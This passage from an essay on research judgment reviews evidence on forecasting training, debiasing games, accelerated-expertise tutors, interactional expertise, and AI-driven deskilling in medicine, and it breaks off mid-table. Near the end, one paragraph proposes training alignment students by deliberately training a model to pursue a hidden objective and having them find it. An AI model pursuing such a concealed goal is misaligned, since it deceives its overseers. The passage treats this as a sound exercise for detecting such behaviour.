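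The veterans had received feedback, but not much. In the first year, the average untrained forecaster made 87 forecasts on roughly 64 questions, and could wait months to learn an outcome. She also learned little from each outcome. If she gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, she can't tell whether she should have said 5% or 40%. Nobody assigned people to come back, so the veterans may also have differed from the newcomers in other ways.

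People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. Part of this is due to the scoring, since the forecaster in the example above would have scored 0.18 if she had stayed at 30%. People who revise often may also follow the news more closely.

Extra effort, including more frequent updating, is unlikely to be the main reason training improved forecasts. Trained forecasters made slightly fewer forecasts in total than untrained ones, and in the fourth year they spent about as long on the task (3.7 hours a week, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group). They returned to the same question more often, and in two of the four years this seemed to account for part of their advantage. But the gain from training was largest in the second year, when both groups revised about equally often, and smallest in the third, when trained forecasters made more than twice as many forecasts per question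 as untrained ones.

The third year's training also included advice to pick questions on which the forecaster had an advantage. The scoring adjusted for questions that everyone found hard, but not for a forecaster's special knowledge of, say, Turkish politics. Some of that year's gain may therefore have come from people choosing questions that suited them rather than from greater skill at answering them.

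In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which parts of the training they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes averaged a score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box. Using the political advice was not associated with greater accuracy. We can't tell from these figures which advice worked, because people may find comparison classes most easily on predictable questions. Forecasts that cited a post-mortem of earlier mistakes had the worst average, presumably because people hold post-mortems after doing badly.

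People who scored well on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were more accurate, while determination made little difference. Together with training and updating, these measures explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy. Past accuracy was a better predictor. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next, which corresponds to about 42% of the variation. The project named the top 2% of each year's forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept the title the following year. An organisation that wants good forecasts may therefore gain more by recording forecasters' accuracy and choosing the best than by training everyone, much as ICML's organisers found good reviewers by giving candidates a trial paper.

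### Who stayed to the end?

Chang and colleagues analysed only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. They thought anyone who answered fewer probably wasn't taking the task seriously, and the project didn't pay those people or invite them back. But dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ. If careless people found the training boring and quit, the trained group would look more accurate even if nobody had learned anything.

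If the least accurate fifth of the trained group had dropped out and nobody had left the untrained group, the remaining trained forecasters' average accuracy would have risen by about 0.35 standard deviations. That is enough to explain the results of the third and fourth years, when trained forecasters led by about 0.3, but not those of the first two, when they led by 0.5 and 0.6. The assumption is also extreme, because people who drop out are rarely exactly the worst performers. Drop-out may have inflated the gains, but it probably doesn't explain them.

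The results are less convincing for newcomers after the first year. In the first year, when everyone was new, there was a clear difference between trained and untrained forecasters. In the last three years, trained newcomers were 10%, 3% and 7% more accurate than untrained newcomers, but none of these differences was significant on its own.

### Bias and noise

The training warned people about biases, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Bias, Information, Noise* that it worked mostly by reducing noise, meaning random variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

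They explain the difference between information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster predicts the chance of two heads. Before seeing any toss, she should say 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and this variation comes from information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36% before seeing any toss, which is bias. If she sees a toss of some other coin and mistakes it for the first toss, she will again say 50% or 0%, but this variation is pure noise.

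To measure these in real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues imagined a hidden quantity *Z*\* that adds up all the evidence for and against an event, which happens if *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the evidence is *Z*. Then

- bias = E[*Z*] − E[*Z*\*]
- information = Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)
- noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)

where E is the average, Var measures how much a quantity varies and Cov measures how far two quantities vary together. They fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Among people who worked alone, noise was 0.91 without training and 0.70 with it. Bias (0.46 and 0.45) and information (0.34 in both groups) hardly differed.

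The table shows how much each component contributed to better scores, as a percentage of the comparison group's score. Here the Brier scores run from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18 and 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
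| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The percentages are estimates from the model, so they don't add up exactly to the change in the actual scores.

Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. A forecaster who has learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1 may be less likely to treat the two as interchangeable. But part of the result comes from counting overconfidence as noise, which they do because an overconfident forecaster goes too high on some questions and too low on others. Most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias, and Chang and colleagues report that the training reduced it.

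Training left a good deal of bias, in the ordinary sense of leaning one way. Both trained and untrained individuals tended to overestimate the chance that something would change. By the model's estimate, the status quo changed in about 19% of the questions. Someone who gave a 19% chance of change every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the trained individuals' 0.19. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, but giving 30% every time would have scored about 0.17, which is still better than the average for trained volunteers, who had just learned about comparison classes.

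### Debiasing games

IARPA also paid for a test of whether the effects of training against bias last. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a one-hour computer game or watch a 30-minute video, each covering three biases. They measured bias before the training, immediately after and two or three months later.

| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall in bias at follow-up |
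|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after two months |
| First video | 19% | 20% after two months |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after three months |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after three months |

Players could practise and got feedback on how biased their own answers had been, which may be why the games generally worked better. By contrast, the gains from the *BMJ*'s training for reviewers disappeared within six months.

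One of the biases was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. In one exercise, a baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. The player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The right test is to go back to sugar and keep everything else the same. A doctoral student needs the same reasoning to choose a control. The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and they also improved on three others that it hadn't covered.

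The experiments had no untrained group, though. Everyone took similar tests three times, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tests. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session skipped the follow-up.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game would help people who didn't know they were being tested for bias. Business students in Paris played it as a free extra. In an ordinary class, they also had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day, a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, but it was inconclusive by itself. Students had to compare it with a graph of races without failures to see that the engine would almost certainly fail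 in the cold. Researchers can make the same mistake of looking only at failures when they study only the runs that crashed.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The abstract describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these figures give 19%. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the past 11 days, although the groups were too small to rule out some fading of the training's effect.

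Students played the game before or after the case depending on which session they had signed up for. The trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, perhaps because of the game or because more careful students signed up early. The result held after adjustment for those scores and for grades, and also among students who had played within a day before or after the case, though most trained students still chose to race. Sellier and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. They also gave students no case in which racing was the right choice, so the game may have made students more cautious rather than better at weighing evidence.

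Feedback doesn't always help. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people to be better calibrated, which means being right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. Those who started out badly calibrated improved a lot after one session of 200 questions with feedback, but hardly at all over the next ten sessions. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement from either of two kinds of feedback. One group saw a score after every answer and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident.

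### The forecasts that researchers make

Some research questions are a lot like the tournament questions because they have a definite answer within months and there are similar cases to compare them with. Examples are whether a finding will replicate and whether a new method will beat the old one by the end of March. If 12 of a laboratory's last 40 ideas beat the method they were meant to replace, a researcher should start at about 30% for the next one, however excited she is about it. She can learn that rule in an hour, but she can use it only if the laboratory has kept a record of its failures.

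None of these trials tested whether training improves forecasts of research results. There is some reason to expect it would, since the tournament questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola, and AI Impacts notes that people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. If training helps mainly by reducing noise, a research group could get some of the same benefit without training anyone, by averaging several people's independent forecasts.

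Strategic decisions are much less like the tournament, because their results come slowly and nobody supplies the questions. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' predictions of political events five years ahead were close to chance, and it can take at least that long to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile. People may also never agree on what counts as success.

Tetlock has suggested replacing a large, vague question with several smaller ones that bear on it. A group that wants to know whether a line of work will matter could ask whether two other laboratories will use its method within a year, or whether an effect will persist in a model ten times larger. Forecasters could be scored on their answers to each of these questions. But somebody would still have to decide which small questions are good evidence about the large one, and the Good Judgment Project didn't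 train or score anyone on that.

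## Can years of experience be compressed into months?

An hour of training made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers roughly 10% more accurate, which is useful but doesn't replace the experience of a career. In a few other jobs, beginners have matched or beaten experienced people after minutes, hours or weeks of specially designed practice. The most ambitious attempt was a course for computer technicians in the US Navy.

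### Sixteen weeks against nine years

Technicians on Navy ships were referring about 5,000 computer faults a year that they couldn't fix to civilian experts on shore. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a "Digital Tutor", a computer program intended to turn new recruits into experts in 16 weeks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the program worked and how its students did. Fletcher and Morrison worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which evaluated the project independently.

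The designers first auditioned specialists by having each tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24 who knew the subject and taught it well. These tutors taught nearly all of a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the designers recorded them. The software then imitated the tutors. It explained an idea, gave the student a fault to fix on the same systems that ships used, and tracked each step. When a student got stuck, it asked questions and rarely gave the answer. Students who finished a topic early got harder problems. Students typically spent six hours a day with the software and two in a study hall with a Navy instructor.

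In 2012 Fletcher and Morrison compared 12 graduates with 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years' experience and whose commands considered them especially capable. A third group of 12 had just finished a 35-week classroom course. Teams of three spent two and a half days fixing faults, and everyone also took other tests.

| | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Experienced technicians, 9.6 years | Classroom course, 35 weeks |
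|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Faults fixed | 104 (74%) | 52 (52%) | 33 (38%) |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Unnecessary steps, per attempt | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Written test, out of 349 | 272 | 132 | 164 |
| Interview rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 69% | 45% |

The troubleshooting test was probably harder for the experienced technicians than their usual work. It used faults taken from 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to shore, so it tested problems that people like these technicians had already failed to fix and left out the ones they solved every day. On the other hand, these were the faults the Navy most needed someone to fix. Fletcher and Morrison also think the written test put the experienced group at a disadvantage, because technicians on large ships often have to specialise.

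Each group had only four teams, but an earlier test of individuals gave a similar result. Twenty students who had spent seven weeks on an unfinished version of the tutor averaged 26.6 points for troubleshooting, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. No experienced technicians did the troubleshooting exercise in that test.

Much of the benefit may have come from the lessons and the one-to-one practice rather than the software. Students of the human tutors also outscored experienced technicians at troubleshooting, by 121 points to 89, though with only four teams on each side this could be due to chance. Their lead on the written test is unlikely to be due to chance.

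The exception was security, where experienced technicians scored higher than both the human tutors' students and the Digital Tutor's, though neither difference was statistically significant. The expert due to teach security had to return to his command shortly after the human-taught course began, and his replacements knew less and mostly lectured. The course seems to have worked only where the designers could find an outstanding expert who could also teach.

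A later version trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed, in 18 weeks. Six months afterwards, all but one of those who had looked for computing jobs had found work in the field, at a median salary of $73,000. That was about what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. There was no comparison group.

### Faults that rarely happen

An earlier tutor, Sherlock, taught Air Force technicians to find faults in the equipment used to test electronics from F-15 fighters. The hardest faults are rare, so a technician might see very few in years of work. Sherlock presented 34 problems, with hints that became more explicit if the technician stayed stuck. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* reports that airmen spent an average of 20 hours on it in its first field trial, at two F-15 wings.

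Sherlock's developers estimated that 20 to 25 hours of training improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job, according to Fletcher and Morrison. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* describes the research as a partnership between an Air Force laboratory and Alan Lesgold's centre at the University of Pittsburgh. The people who built Sherlock therefore also tested it, so the four-year estimate deserves more caution than the Navy results.

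There is better evidence that Sherlock taught something. Researchers randomly assigned 41 airmen either to use the tutor for one and a half to two hours a day, over an average of seven days, or to keep working with senior technicians. The tutored airmen did better afterwards, even on equipment that was completely new to them. The comparison group had spent those hours in ordinary on-the-job training, so extra training time alone doesn't explain the difference.

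### One minute on chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as soon as possible, because the males will never lay. Professional sexers do this by looking at a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, but they say they often have no idea how they decide.

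The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at published photographs of the beads on and off for almost two decades without working out how males differed from females. He and Margaret Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females.

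Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, gave students and staff at a Californian university this rule on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. Their accuracy on 18 photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%, while five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72%. People at another university, who took the test twice without seeing the rule, did slightly worse the second time.

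Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job, which also takes very skilful hands. Most of the photographs showed rare and difficult types, and a professional holding a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the beginners had learned part of what the professionals knew. Across the photographs, the correlation between the beginners' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the beginners read the rule to 0.82 afterwards, so both groups now found the same photographs difficult. In Collins's terms, some of the professionals' tacit knowledge was relational. They could show someone what mattered when asked the right question, but none of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram like this one in training.

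The professionals said they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent much of the later period learning very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types would speed up learning, since trainees wouldn't have to wait for a chick of each type to hatch.

### Reading heart traces

Kellman and Krasne (2018), in *Accelerating expertise*, did something similar with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Their software covers 15 diagnoses, with about 30 to 40 patients' tracings for each. A trainee has 30 seconds to choose among four answers, then sees the correct one and the features that point to it. If she gets a diagnosis wrong, the software soon shows her another example of it, but if she is right and quick, it waits much longer. Once she has identified a diagnosis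 correctly three times in a row, each within 15 seconds, the software stops showing it.

Third-year medical students took about an hour and a half to finish, and emergency medicine residents took 40 minutes. Everyone took a test before and after, with tracings but no feedback.

| | Correct, before | Correct, after | Correct within 15 seconds, before | Correct within 15 seconds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
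| Third-year students | 54% | 86% | 30% | 66% |
| Fourth-year students | 58% | 85% | 33% | 68% |
| Residents in their second or third year | 76% | 90% | 46% | 78% |

After training, the students were more accurate than the residents had been before it. But the residents were only a few years ahead of them, and the test was very similar to the training. The test also offered four possible answers, which doctors don't get with real patients. Kellman and Krasne were evaluating a method they had developed, and US patents cover parts of it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

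Much of the benefit had faded a year later, when people who had used the module got 67% right, compared with 58% for people who had never used it. That 9-point lead was about a third of the fourth-year students' immediate gain. The lead in fast, correct answers was 17 points, about half the immediate gain on that measure. Students would probably need refresher sessions to maintain their initial level.

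The same approach can help people recognise new examples of a disease under the microscope, which is hard for students who have learned from only one example. In *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (2013), Krasne, Hillman and colleagues found that first- and second-year students still did much better on a delayed test than before training.

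### How the training works

These programmes saved time in two main ways. Their designers found out what experts pay attention to, and gave learners far more useful cases per hour than a normal job provides. Most programmes also gave learners immediate feedback, and the Digital Tutor set harder problems as learners improved.

The importance of each ingredient depends on the task. The chick study included no practice or feedback, because one simple rule was enough for most of the photographs. ECGs can show many patterns, and a student who has read a description of one may still fail to recognise it in a new patient, so she needs to see a lot of examples. A technician with a broken network has to choose a series of tests and interpret each one, so the Navy's designers gave students whole faults to work through and questioned them about their reasoning.

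Designed practice can probably save the most time in jobs that involve a lot of waiting. At three projects a year, a researcher with a 60% success rate would need 65 years to produce the 194 outcomes calculated earlier. If she could study a finished project in 15 minutes, make her own prediction and then see what happened, she could get through that many in under 50 hours. She would learn less from each one than from doing the project herself, but even if she learned much less, she could still learn faster overall.

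All four programmes taught problems with definite answers, though. People can see whether the network works again and can eventually find out whether a chick is male. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, has a method called ShadowBox for decisions that have no such answer. Trainees work through a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank the options and write down their reasons, then compare both with those of a small panel of experts.

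The panel's reasons are probably the most useful part. A trainee who made the same choice as the panel may find that she overlooked what worried its members. ShadowBox also doesn't require an expert to be present, so a few experts can teach many people. But agreeing with the panel more is an improvement only if its members have good judgment.

### Exercises that researchers recommend

AI researchers have come up with similar exercises without the software. In the first of Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, a student writes a list of research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they disagree about. Olah also recommends watching what happens when somebody else tries an idea the student had but never pursued. She can then check her expectations against the result without doing the work herself.

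In other exercises, students make a prediction before seeing the answer. Neel Nanda advises students to guess what a mentor will say before asking. Students can do the same with papers by reading the introduction, designing their own experiment, then reading the methods and predicting the results. Writing the prediction down matters because results tend to look obvious afterwards.

Olah thinks exercises like his helped him and some of the people he has mentored, but he says he is hardly an expert. His impression is much weaker evidence than the Navy had. To test the exercises, a training programme could randomly assign half of its students to do them for three months, then ask all the students to predict the results of the same unpublished experiments.

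A mentor's rating is a much less accurate signal than the result of an experiment, but it is so much faster that it could still be worth having. Suppose again that 60% of a student's ideas are good. If her mentor judges each idea correctly 80% of the time, she would need 543 ratings to show that she does better than 50%. If the mentor is right only 60% of the time, her success rate will appear to be

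0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%,

and she would need about 4,900. At ten ideas an hour, that is 54 hours with the good mentor and 490 with the poor one. Even 490 hours is a lot less than 65 years.

This works only if the mentor's mistakes are random. If he undervalues a whole line of research, more ratings will teach her to undervalue it too. If he is right only half the time, his ratings contain no information, however many she collects. That possibility is hard to dismiss because the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas, though the pairs were deliberately difficult.

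Some researchers who replied to Olah distrust mentors for this reason. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everyone at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now. A student could ask two mentors from different research groups to rate the same list of ideas. If they disagree about an idea, at least one is wrong, and the idea may be worth testing.

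### A case library for alignment research

A case library would let students practise on real decisions instead of relying entirely on a mentor's opinion. It would need records of what researchers knew when they made each decision, with everything they learned later hidden until the student had answered.

| Case | What the student decides | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A finished project, shown only as a proposal | Whether to fund it and what it will find | The results, including later attempts by other groups |
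| A project stopped at week ten | Whether to continue, change course or give up | What happened next, but only for the option the team chose |
| An odd result | Whether it is a bug, chance or a real effect, and which experiment would tell | The team's eventual diagnosis |
| Two competing methods | Which one does better on a benchmark | The published comparison |
| A mixture of sound and flawed papers | Which results to rely on, and why | Errors that somebody planted, or that later work exposed |

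Some of the practice material already exists in Si and colleagues' 43 language-processing projects and Wen and colleagues' thousands of paired ideas. Neither set is mainly about alignment, but students could use them while alignment researchers put together their own.

The most valuable cases would be the hardest to collect. Research groups would have to share their abandoned projects, with the original plans and an honest account of what went wrong. Someone would also have to interview the researchers soon after each decision, before they forgot what they had been unsure about.

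The library would need both sound and flawed papers, in roughly the proportions researchers meet in practice. The instructors should count false alarms and keep some cases back for a final test, preferably ones written by other people. They should also leave out or disguise famous results, because a student who remembers how a project ended isn't practising judgment.

A library of this kind would be easiest to build for tactical judgment. Kellman and Krasne used roughly 450 to 600 tracings to cover 15 diagnoses. A large laboratory probably produces hundreds of odd results a year, so it could collect a similar number of cases about bugs and chance effects. Research directions are much scarcer, and because alignment is a young field, few of its directions have clearly succeeded or failed.

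The answers would also be less reliable, because a student who rejects a good idea will seem right if the project failed for some other reason, such as a coding error. Instructors could reduce this problem by choosing ideas that several groups have tried, and by scoring a student's reasons as well as her verdict. Somebody would also have to keep removing cases whose lessons are out of date.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

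Some of the most important questions in alignment have no finished cases. Nobody yet knows which of today's safety methods will still work on AI systems far more capable than the people checking them, so a library of cases can't include that outcome, however many researchers contribute.

A ShadowBox panel could give its opinion instead, but the experts may disagree, as the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often did. A student could still learn from reading both sides' reasons, but the instructors shouldn't score her on matching the majority.

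Researchers can also create cases with known answers by planting the problem themselves. For example, they can train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask students to find it, much as the Navy's examiners set up faults in a working network. Students would get fast, accurate feedback on a skill that matters for alignment. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so success could make students overconfident.

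## Can someone judge research well without having done it?

A student who worked through a case library would learn to judge other people's research. It is hard to say whether that could replace doing research herself, because nearly everyone who judges research for a living began by doing it. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the TEA laser, is a partial exception. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, but never became a physicist.

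### Two kinds of expertise

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language and reasoning without that ability. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins claims only interactional expertise for himself. He could discuss the physics over lunch and "do a pretty good job of it", but he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

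Collins and Evans think people can understand a practice without taking part in it, if they talk enough with practitioners. Many philosophers have thought that taking part is necessary. Collins and Evans tested their view by asking blind people to pretend to be sighted, and sighted people to pretend to be blind, while a questioner tried to catch them out. The blind people were much better at pretending. They had spent their lives among people who talk about what they see, while few of the sighted people had talked much with blind people.

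In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) describe this kind of expertise as the medium of communication in peer review and on review committees. If they are right, someone who has never done research might be able to oversee it after years of talking to researchers.

### The sociologist and the physicists

To test his own expertise, Collins answered seven questions set by a gravitational-wave physicist, and another physicist in the field answered the same seven. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify his. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

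*Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that he had been studying this community for more than 30 years. For much of that time he had little contact with the physicists, including 22 interviews in the 1970s. But from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop, and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. That decade of close contact was longer than a doctorate.

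All nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the test compared one sociologist, Collins, with one physicist. If the physicist wrote carelessly, Collins would have looked better than he was.

In 2015, when he was going to only about one meeting a year, Collins ran a larger test with eight new questions. One was whether physicists could separate the overlapping signals from two identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. Markers saw the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

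| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues, and well above astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department. Years of conversation with people in the field had helped Collins more than a career in a neighbouring field had helped the astronomers and astrophysicists.

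The marks Collins gave on the test are better evidence of his evaluative judgment than his own answers. He marked the gravitational-wave physicists ten points higher than the astronomers and astrophysicists, and the physicists who marked the test put the gap at eight points. The social scientists who were new to the subject could hardly tell the test-takers apart.

Collins also made a mistake on a question about why a future detector should be underground. He thought the physicists had all answered it wrong. His own answer, about changes in air density, had been right ten years earlier, but he had missed physicists' later finding that tiny ripples in the ground were a bigger problem. A reviewer who has lost touch with a field could confidently reject correct work in the same way.

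### Knowing whom to believe

Physicists already knew the answers to the questions in both tests. Nobody asked Collins to find a mistake in a new analysis or predict which line of research would succeed, so the tests don't show whether interactional expertise is enough to do either.

He had also lost a kind of judgment that the tests didn't measure. Physicists decide which claims to take seriously partly by who is making them. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had lost credibility over his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper that linked his results to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. He says that to an outsider the paper looked like a potential Nobel-winning discovery.

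In September 2015 the physicists began emailing each other about what turned out to be the first real detection. Collins roughly knew 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved, and he thinks he would have known about 40 of them a few years earlier. He could fill a gap in his technical knowledge with a short conversation, but learning whose opinion to trust takes years.

People also need a community to learn interactional expertise from. Collins points out that people can learn the language of tennis by talking to players, but only because somebody plays tennis. If AI systems did nearly all the research in a field, newcomers would have fewer practising researchers to talk to, and those researchers' own knowledge might go out of date, as Collins's did.

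### Scholars and all-stars

Another way to test whether doing research helps is to compare leaders who were good researchers with leaders who weren't. Goodall (2009), in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities*, found that a university's research tends to improve some years after it appoints an accomplished scholar as its head.

A university may improve under a famous scholar for reasons other than the scholar's judgment. It may have hired the scholar as part of a plan to spend more on research, and the money could explain the improvement. The Montana Professor (2010), in a sceptical review of Goodall's book on the subject, lists Goodall's own explanations, which include the leader's credibility, the standard they set and the priorities their appointment signals, as well as expert knowledge.

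Basketball provides better data because teams play often and every game has a winner. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) covers 68 head coaches over seven seasons in the NBA, the top American league.

| Coach's own playing career | Coaches | Average share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% |
| Played in the NBA, but never as an all-star | 26 | 48.8% |
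| NBA all-star | 16 | 53.3% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about seven wins in an 82-game season. The pattern remained after Goodall and colleagues adjusted for each team's spending on players and for lasting differences between teams, which they did because better teams might hire more famous coaches. It also appeared in coaches' first year with a team, before they had much chance to build their own squad. Teams that hired a former NBA player raised their share of wins by 3 to 3.5 percentage points on average, while the share fell by 2.2 points for teams that hired someone who had never played in the NBA.

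These adjustments don't separate what coaches learned by playing from the qualities that made them good players. Goodall and colleagues tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are facts that predict whether a coach was a star but shouldn't affect his results in any other way. One was his height, but they set it to zero for every coach who had never played in the NBA. This variable therefore mostly indicates whether he had played, so it can't show whether playing taught him anything. Former stars might also do well because players listen to them.

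A later study, *The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA* (2024), found a "notable, yet weak" relationship between how well people played and how well they coached. Both basketball studies mainly compare people who played at different levels. A coach who never reached the NBA may still have played for his college, just as most heads of universities have done some research. So this is weak evidence that excelling at the work makes someone a better leader, and we can learn very little from it about people who have never done the work.

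### Learning to recognise good work

Education researchers have tested more directly whether people can learn to judge work without producing it. path2phd's *Developing taste*, an essay by a researcher who supervises students, argues that judging and producing are separate skills and that teachers can train judging on its own. It cites studies in which students improved their judgment by assessing each other's work. In another study, comparing several pieces of work drew students' attention to higher-order features, such as structure, before they could produce expert work themselves. Students also seem to learn standards better from concrete examples than from abstract criteria.

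The main attraction of learning by judging other people's work is speed, as with the case library. The essay's hypothesis is that judging such work by the dozen would develop research taste much faster, and its author reports that this fits their own experience. Biederman and Shiffrar's results with chick-sexing beginners fit it too.

But sexing a chick or looking for a fracture on an X-ray, another of the essay's examples, involves only judging, not producing anything. Student essays are more like research papers, but the students who assess them have usually been writing essays for years. The studies therefore show that people can practise judging separately, but not that they could have become good judges without ever writing anything.

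Spotting a flaw is also a different skill from fixing it. According to path2phd, people can often correct an error once somebody points it out but fail to notice it on their own. Students who evaluated AI-written solutions, by contrast, often saw that something was wrong but rarely worked out the correct principle.

In the invented project on whether courteous training data makes a model deferential, someone trained only to judge papers might sense that the arithmetic result was odd. She would still need to think of asking the model the same sums without a customer's claim, and designing experiments may be the best way to practice that.

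### Surgeons who no longer needed help

Even if doing the work is the best way to learn, automation may leave beginners with less of it to do. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", when a beginner never gets good.

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how robotic surgery unintentionally deprived surgical trainees of practice. He spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed people at other leading institutions. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so trainees assist from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do nearly everything alone. Trainees mostly watched, and only a minority became competent.

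The trainees who succeeded did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, to the detriment of their general training, and practised away from real patients. They found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane didn't assign anyone to these methods, so the trainees who used them may have been more able or determined to begin with.

The same thing could happen in research without anyone deciding to stop training students. A lab head often gives a student an experiment because somebody has to run it. If an agent can run it faster, the only remaining reason to give it to the student is to train her.

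### Colonoscopy without the AI

Experienced people might also lose their skills. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for bowel growths that could turn into cancer, and AI software can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of whether doctors get worse after using AI.

In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

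This was a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who never got the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have started paying less attention because they were used to the software pointing things out.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this milder explanation. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

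| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
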